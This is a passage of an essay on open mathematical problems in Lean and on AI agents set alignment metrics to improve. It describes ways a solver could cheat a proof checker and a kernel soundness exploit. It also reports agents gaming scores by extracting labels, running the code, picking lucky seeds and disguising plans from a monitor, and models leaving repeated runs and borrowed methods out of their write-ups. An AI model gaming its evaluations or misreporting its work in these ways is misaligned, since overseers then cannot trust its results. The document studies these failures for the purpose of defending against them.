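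In an audit of remaining faults, the maintainers froze a random sample of 100 statements that were not open conjectures and later found at least 14 of them unfaithful. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four could not be proved as written. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. So a misformalization usually doesn't produce a literal solution. It is about as likely to make the task impossible, which is harder to notice because a failed attempt looks the same as a failure on a hard problem.

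Even two trivial shortcuts per hundred statements can account for most accepted proofs when true solutions are rare. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 open conjectures with shortcuts at that rate and finds them all, returning 20 literal solutions. If it can truly solve only five conjectures, 80% of its accepted proofs are literal, which is consistent with AlphaProof's mostly literal results. If it can truly solve 130, the share falls to 13%. The second case is no longer far-fetched, since 13 of 100 open conjectures in another frozen sample have received formal proofs. An accepted proof from a stronger solver is therefore more likely to be a true solution, provided that the number of shortcuts the solver can find doesn't grow as fast as the number of true solutions.

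### Are new errors becoming rarer?

The total of 291 repairs isn't enough to answer this, because it doesn't show how many errors people introduced or found each month. The collection has also grown steadily, and most recent contributors use AI tools to write statements, so a change in the number of repairs could have several causes. If 14% of the 5,917 statements that are not open conjectures were unfaithful, that would be about 830 statements, nearly three times the number of repairs so far. This estimate is rough because a sample of 100 is compatible with rates from about 9% to 22%, and the maintainers have repaired some of these statements since they froze the sample.

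The histories of individual statements are more informative. Problem 128 needed at least four changes, one to add the missing word "induced" and others to fix errors in how the formal version described the network and counted its points. Problem 274 asks whether a group (a set with an operation similar to addition) can be divided in a certain way into pieces of different sizes. One change corrected the formal meaning of "divided". A much later one changed the statement from being about a fixed group to asking whether any group can be divided this way. Both series of corrections have been short, but after the first correction nobody knew that another error remained.

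The maintainers don't correct their frozen samples. They put repairs in the next version, so a result always refers to one exact text. A setter who edits a live problem statement without keeping old versions may be unable to tell which text a solver satisfied.

### Three problems from Erdős

Almost half of the statements come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. He died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collected the problems on a website and worked out the most sensible version of the unclear ones.

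Problem 124 concerns which numbers are sums of powers of certain other numbers. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) told a forum of Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, replied that someone had to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

He had noticed that something seemed wrong with the statement. *Formal Conjectures* confirms that it contained an unintended condition. An extra condition makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases. But Aristotle's proof never used the condition, so the theorem also holds without it.

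Bloom raised a different objection about three hours after the first message. Erdős had asked two versions of the question, a harder one in a paper with three co-authors in 1996 and an easier one in two obscure lists of problems in 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier one with a short argument that doesn't appear to apply to the harder one. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant to ask the easier question.

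Checking for the two faults therefore required different evidence. Anyone who could read Lean could check whether the proof used the extra condition, but they could not tell from the Lean code which question Erdős meant, because the formal statement now matched a statement he had published.

Problem 728 is about how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. As stated, it had trivial answers. If *a* and *b* both equal *n*, the two products are equal, so the condition holds and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*. Erdős was interested in a much smaller excess, roughly proportional to the logarithm of *n*. For *n* = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm is about 14, while the trivial answer gives an excess of a million.

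Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had written from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the vague question, but nobody could be sure it was the intended one. Participants on Bloom's website agreed to call it a partial result and identified the version they considered the real problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof.

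The new theorem requires *a* and *b* to stay between *εn* and (1 − *ε*)*n* for some small *ε*, and puts the excess between two chosen multiples of log *n*. The repaired text in *Formal Conjectures* limits the excess from above, which also rules out the trivial answer without directly setting an upper limit on *a* and *b*. Both changes exclude a whole family of answers rather than one example. Modified versions of the solution's argument also solve problems 729 and 401.

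Problem 978 was found to need more conditions through several attempts to formalize it, rather than through a solution. The problem asks whether infinitely many values of a polynomial *f* of degree *k* are (*k* − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. If *k* = 3, only 1 and −1 qualify, and a polynomial of degree 3 can't take those values infinitely often. If *k* = 5 and every value of *f* is divisible by 8, none of the values is cube-free. The revised problem requires *k* to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same prime raised to the power *k* − 2.

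Mathematicians who read the original text probably supplied most of these conditions without noticing. The setter of an alignment problem could likewise have someone write it formally before any solver sees it. That would expose missing conditions of this kind, but it would do little about a question that Erdős, or the setter, had written down wrong.

### Nine statements, seven problems

In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind announced that the agent AlphaProof Nexus had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. The agent runs a Gemini language model in a loop and calls AlphaProof for parts of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine formal statements belonged to only seven problems.

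| Problem | What the agent settled | Result for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The problem | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker conjecture, which it disproved | Resolved, since the original conjecture is then false too |
| 741 | Two readings of the word "density" | Marked as solved, with one reading still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

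The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that its share of the first *N* numbers approaches as *N* grows. If that share keeps rising and falling instead of settling down, mathematicians use an upper density and a lower density. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and nobody has settled it for lower density.

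All nine proofs were valid. The number of problems solved ranges from four to nine depending on who counts and how, and some of the difference comes from how contributors divided problems into formal statements. A setter who pays for each accepted submission would have the same difficulty counting solved problems.

When Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their own benchmark, some problems had several possible readings. For these, Bloom picked the reading that best matched the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest. This is a sensible rule because a solver will tend to find the easiest reading first. It requires someone who can list the readings and rank them by difficulty, and Bloom could do both.

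The benchmark also excludes some results that mathematicians would value, because it accepts only a proof or a disproof. Showing that a conjecture implies another famous open problem would not count, even though it may be the most anyone can prove about the conjecture for decades.

### Six ways to cheat a checker

A solver can also attack the program that checks the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom check proofs with Comparator, which Lean's developers designed for submissions from someone actively trying to cheat. The table lists six kinds of attack they considered and how their setup stops each one.

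| What a solver might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Alter its own copy of Lean, the mathematical library or the problem file | Only the text of the proof leaves the solver's machine |
| Hide code in the proof that runs while Lean processes it and changes the verdict | Lean processes the proof in a sealed environment, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside |
| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The theorem must be identical to a trusted copy |
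| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition that the conjecture depends on must also be identical |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave "sorry" in place | Only Lean's three standard axioms are allowed |
| Turn off or bypass the kernel's check | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

None of these measures refers to a particular trick. A list of forbidden redefinitions would encourage a solver to use the nearest unblocked strategy, but requiring all the definitions to match also rules out redefinitions that nobody has thought of. Each measure works like a patch that refers to only one feature in the ten-dimensional cube. Such a rule is possible because there is a trusted copy to compare with, but a setter has no such copy for "the operators are properly informed".

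The setup still relies on the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment. Other benchmarks of open problems rely on much more. Some require an object, such as a formula or a network, which a separate program checks. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one that accepts a formula if it matches a number to high precision. A solver could pass that test by typing in the number, so the benchmark uses a language model to reject such entries. The organisers of another benchmark removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs that checked them couldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough.

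### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a *soundness* bug in the kernel itself, meaning a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable, because the attack needed hostile code running in the same process as the kernel.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. For example, the sequence from 6 is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for decades.

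Lean's developers explained the trick in an account excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets people define a new type of object by describing how to build it, and the definition can refer to itself inside another type. For example, a tree can consist of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles this by generating a helper type. If a parameter wasn't used to build the objects, it disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file, produced with AI assistance, put an invalid expression in that unchecked place and derived a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

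On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short example and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix within an hour. They warned that this bug, unlike Hulin's, worked even against Comparator.

Using a second checker should help. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, only one proof in a million would get past both. That calculation doesn't apply to a proof built to exploit faults in both checkers. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda inspected the place that the kernel ignored, but the old version had an unrelated bug that let it accept an expression in the file. The current version of nanoda rejected the file, so anyone who had kept both programs up to date would have been safe even before the kernel was fixed.

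Lean's list of 10 August contains five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could fool Comparator. On 21 August Lean reported more bugs, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. One of these came from a shortcut in how the kernel compared expressions. The comparison is cautious and sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. But once the kernel had matched *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, it treated *A* and *C* as equal too, even if comparing them directly would have failed. The result therefore depended on the order of the comparisons, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits on this inconsistency. The fix makes the result depend only on the two expressions being compared.

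Another bug in that release got past nanoda. The first fix was incomplete because another part of the kernel had its own copy of the faulty code. In September Lean again described three soundness issues found by AI testing, which may overlap with those from August. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, had said of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening", according to Openwall (2026).

### Statement or checker?

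In the summer of 2026, stronger AI models kept finding new holes in the checker, which people had trusted with important proofs. Judging by that summer, repairs to the checker were far from converging, but they are still more likely to end than repairs to the statements.

Everyone agrees that a checker is broken if it accepts a proof that 0 = 1, whatever its developers intended. An AI system can therefore search for such failures without a person judging the results. All 7,559 statements depend on the same kernel, so one fix to it protects them all, whereas repairing problem 728 did not help with problem 978. Because soundness is an exact property, researchers can also try to prove that a checker is sound, as they have done for checkers of some other logical systems. Such a proof would end the search for soundness bugs, except for faults in the surrounding software and hardware.

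A single formal statement may become faithful after a few repairs, as many probably have. But no program can certify that a statement is faithful, and proving the statement doesn't establish it either, as problem 124 showed. Each new statement may also contain errors, so the collection as a whole can converge only if people stop adding to it or learn to write statements that are right the first time.

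Checking the proof, the more exact half of the acceptance test, therefore has better prospects than checking what the definitions mean, although it did worse in public that summer. This is not very reassuring for an alignment problem. Better software can make it nearly impossible for an invalid proof that an agent allows itself to be switched off to pass, but it can't show that "allows" means what an operator would want. There is no clear point at which repairs to that definition are finished.

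Contributors often reduce this risk by writing the formal statement before anyone has a solution, so a solver can't choose a convenient wording afterwards. When OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down under an outside force, its formal proof used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes. A setter who lets solvers formalize the problem themselves loses this protection.

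### Recognising a literal solution in mathematics

People found the faults in problems 124 and 728 within days, and in one case within hours. This was partly because the solutions were public and many people wanted to understand them, and partly because mathematicians have a fairly good sense of what a problem is for and how hard it ought to be. When a question that has been open for thirty years is solved in half a page, they look for a loophole. The answer *a* = *b* = *n* is recognizable as one because it would make problem 728 an exercise for beginners.

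In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Joseph Myers said that when someone finds a problem's literal statement much easier than intended, they usually reformulate it to keep the idea and remove the easy argument. This works if people understand the idea similarly enough to agree on the new text, as they did for problem 728. They agreed less fully on the meaning of "density" in problem 741, although every reading was precise.

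A long record of failed attempts also helps, because it shows that the obvious tricks don't work. Problem 124 had no such record. It had been open for thirty years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it, so its age was weak evidence that it was hard. A newly written alignment problem has no history at all, so a short solution might be a loophole, or the problem might just be easy.

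AI is making the ease of a solution less useful as a warning sign. Erdős's problem 1, which he posed in 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 27 hours for $405. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. According to Quanta Magazine, he sees more and more AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. A trivial answer in one of these papers could go unnoticed for much longer than the trivial answers to problems 124 and 728 did.

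## Experiment: AI agents given an alignment metric to improve

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an alignment problem and were scored by a single number. The researchers who set the problem found the agents exploiting loopholes, patched the test and saw new loopholes appear. Unlike most of Erdős's problems, this one had no old papers that someone repairing it could consult to find out what it meant. The experiment is closer than any contest or problem collection to a laboratory giving a written alignment problem to outside solvers.

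### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. *Weak-to-strong supervision* simulates this with two AI models. The weaker model stands in for the human and labels training examples, often wrongly, and the stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers hope to train the stronger model to use its existing knowledge to make up for the weaker model's mistakes.

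In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find better ways of doing this. In the main task, a model reads two replies from a chatbot and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the student had 4 billion.

The agents had to raise a score called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

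PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches if it trains on correct labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

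The research aimed to find a method that would help people supervise systems smarter than themselves. PGR is a proxy for that goal in two ways, since a small model stands in for a person and judging chat replies stands in for everything people might need to supervise. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

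### Nine agents and a scoring server

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached a best PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent had its own computing environment and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. The agents never received the correct labels for the test data. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a score.

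Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas, much as the ELK entrants had, and finished at almost three times the human score instead of more than four times. Some successful ideas were simple. One, which reached 0.68, was to train the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

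The 0.97 was measured on held-out data, including questions from different sources than the training data, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test scores guided their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test data "essentially" a validation set. The 0.97 is like a Kaggle entrant's public leaderboard score, which is computed on one part of the hidden data, without a second part to confirm it.

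The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents started with working versions of those methods, could invent new ones and had 800 hours. Nobody gave a group of people the same server, unlimited submissions and the same instruction to raise the score. The experiment can show that AI agents game an alignment metric, but not that they do it more than people would.

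### How the agents gamed the score

The agents had real ideas, but they also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds, none of which they had predicted before running the agents.

The clearest literal solution came from a second task, in which the student had to judge whether code was correct. An agent wrote tests, ran the code and read off the answer. A sensible programmer would do the same, but this makes both the teacher and the student unnecessary, and the experiment was meant to prepare for work that people cannot check by running code.

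Other agents found shortcuts in the data. In a third task, judging answers to mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In the coding task, Wen and colleagues had worried that a model might learn to recognize the style of the AI system that wrote the code, so they collected code from many systems. An agent then worked out which pieces of code came from the same system and which systems were right more often. This is a good example of the nearest unblocked strategy, because it relies on the same kind of clue the setters had tried to remove.

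These shortcuts also worked on the test questions from different sources. The most common answer to a mathematics problem is probably right in most collections of problems, so a setter can't rely on success on unfamiliar questions as a sign that a method is sound.

The agents also exploited the randomness in neural network training, which makes the same method give slightly different results each time. In the extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

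Using the invented figures from before, suppose every copy has a true accuracy of 70%, which is a PGR of 0.5, and measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The best of 100 copies will then measure about 72.5%, a PGR of 0.63, even though the method has not improved.

Finally, the agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. Each test example has only two possible labels, so an agent can change only one prediction and see whether the score goes up or down. With 1,000 test examples, 1,001 submissions would reveal every label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Five labels out of 1,000 can add at most half a percentage point of accuracy, or 0.025 to the PGR in the invented case. The most blatant hack may therefore have raised the score less than picking lucky seeds did.

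Anthropic disqualified the entries it found to be hacked, so those hacks do not explain the 0.97. Luck is harder to remove because it inflates the best score even when no entry is hacked.

### Patches and caps

Wen and colleagues patched the environment, and the agents found new and unexpected ways to hack it. This is direct evidence that closing loopholes one at a time can fail against AI solvers on an alignment problem. But it covers only a few rounds of patching on one metric, and they do not report how many patches they made or whether new hacks took longer to appear. After so few rounds, a process that would finish after 20 patches could look the same as one that would never finish.

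The researchers also considered limiting the number of submissions, which would reduce the information the agents could get from the server whatever trick they used. Only very tight limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed the hacks. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks again.

With ten submissions, an agent that changes one prediction at a time can learn at most nine labels, which is too few to matter much. But an honest agent also gets only ten chances to find out whether an idea works. The limit doesn't stop the coding hack, because an agent that runs the code has the answers before it submits anything.

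The four kinds of gaming are only the ones the setters noticed, whereas Wentworth's argument and the warnings of Bowkis and colleagues concern failures that reviewers miss. The setters had the correct labels, could read the agents' code and knew that a PGR near 1 from a trivial method was suspicious. The setter of a vaguer problem would lack these advantages.

Their main advice is to test every idea that agents discover on entirely new datasets. This deals with several hacks at once, including ones nobody has seen. Labels extracted from one test are useless on another, and a random seed that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again. But the new data has to differ in a way that makes the hack fail. Running the code would work on any collection of runnable programs, so another coding dataset would not expose that hack.

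### Real ideas that failed to travel

As they advise others to do, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods for chat replies to mathematics and coding. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove parts. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the best human-tuned score. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than no improvement on coding. That method relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much weaker at judging code.

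They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the small models. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

The method that failed is a reasonable piece of research. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples, combines that with the strong model's own opinion, and trains on the corrected labels. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, whichever reply is better. The strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two:

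(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The corrected label therefore leans towards reply B. If the strong model instead gives A a 50% chance, the same calculation gives 0.7, which is the teacher's original label. Something like this seems to have happened with Sonnet 4, whose preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their method of measuring those preferences was too crude, since the model had to choose A or B in a single step without reasoning first.

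An agent that runs the code gets its score without any weak-to-strong supervision. This method, by contrast, used the teacher's labels and the student's knowledge as intended, and it worked on the models the agents had. Both results are disappointing for a laboratory that wants to train Sonnet 4, but they need different remedies. A more secure server would stop agents from extracting labels, but it would not fix a method that depends on a feature of one small model. Testing on several models might have revealed that dependence early.

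Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. The setter's work has become harder, even though agents now do much of the solver's.

### A second study with a stricter test

In August 2026 an overlapping team published a larger study that applied many of these lessons, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The team asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The table compares the earlier hacks with the defences in the new study.

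| What agents did in the first study | What the second study did about it |
|---|---|
| Extracted labels by changing predictions | Agents submit a trained model and never see the test examples |
| Ran the code to get the answers | The trained model has to answer by itself |
| Used shortcuts in a dataset | Three to five benchmarks count towards the score, and another stays hidden |
| Picked lucky random seeds | A monitor searches the agents' records for cheating after each run |

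The overall score is a geometric mean, so a method has to improve every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean is 0. A second monitor reads the code before training and blocks methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model.

All ten behaviours improved over the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and most of the gains also appeared in simulated conversations that were not used to choose the methods. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. This supports the earlier advice to use several datasets and suggests that a better problem statement can help much more than another patch.

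The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had retrained the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of the flagged methods as results.

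Flagged methods took about 3% of the roughly 30 top-three places across the ten behaviours, close to their share of all methods. This is encouraging for a setter who worries about selection, because choosing high scores did not concentrate the cheating that the monitor could detect. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and could share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

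Even without cheating, a method could pass the stricter test while making the model worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, including instruction-following, but they tested instruction-following on only 200 prompts, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times.

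The agents may not have exploited this gap deliberately. A search for higher safety scores tends to sacrifice whatever the check doesn't protect, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes. The setters had listed instruction-following as something to preserve, but measured it too coarsely to hold it constant. More test prompts would shrink the gap, and nobody would need to foresee a particular hack.

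Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on. But the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 noisy ones, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Because the researchers had no chance to game the score by trial and error, this study does not provide the missing human comparison either.

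### Research without a number to climb

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a score that rewarded small improvements. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used no such score. The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the answers as conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate funds for experiments.

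One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike those it was built for. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on either question. The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and records and found no significant reward hacking, meaning no sign that an agent had hidden or distorted results to make its paper look better. The agents tended to begin with attractive claims and drop them when experiments failed. Before the study, seven of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to pick out favourable results.

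The agents did have a kind of proxy, because another copy of the model reviewed their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers.

The agent that was supposed to build a detector tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours, gave up on all of them and eventually wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent had written a paper on the question, as required, but the paper didn't serve the setter's purpose in asking it. Some collaborators thought settling so early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but the study's definition excludes it because the agent did not deceive its reviewer.

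The study's small size limits how well this result supports the claim that gaming comes from metrics. It covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training a language model. Epoch AI scored the inventions and compared them with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

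Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the evaluators compared results after similar amounts of time and left out gains from repeated runs, that figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

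Picking lucky runs therefore appears in both Anthropic studies and in Epoch's, despite their different tasks and scoring systems. As with Chatbot Arena, the remedy is to test the chosen entry again. Here the setter would retrain the chosen method several times with new seeds and count only those results.

The write-ups are harder to fix. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, scored best by building on a partial copy of that method, but left this out of its write-up. A setter who asked for a new method would need to know the existing literature well enough to recognise an old method under a new description.

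GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave it the detector question to check their results. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. METR (2026), however, detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The contrast between Sol's behavior in the Kirgis study and in the metric experiment suggests that having a score to improve encourages gaming, but the two studies also differed in their questions, instructions and software. Measuring the score's effect would require giving the same model the same question with and without a score.
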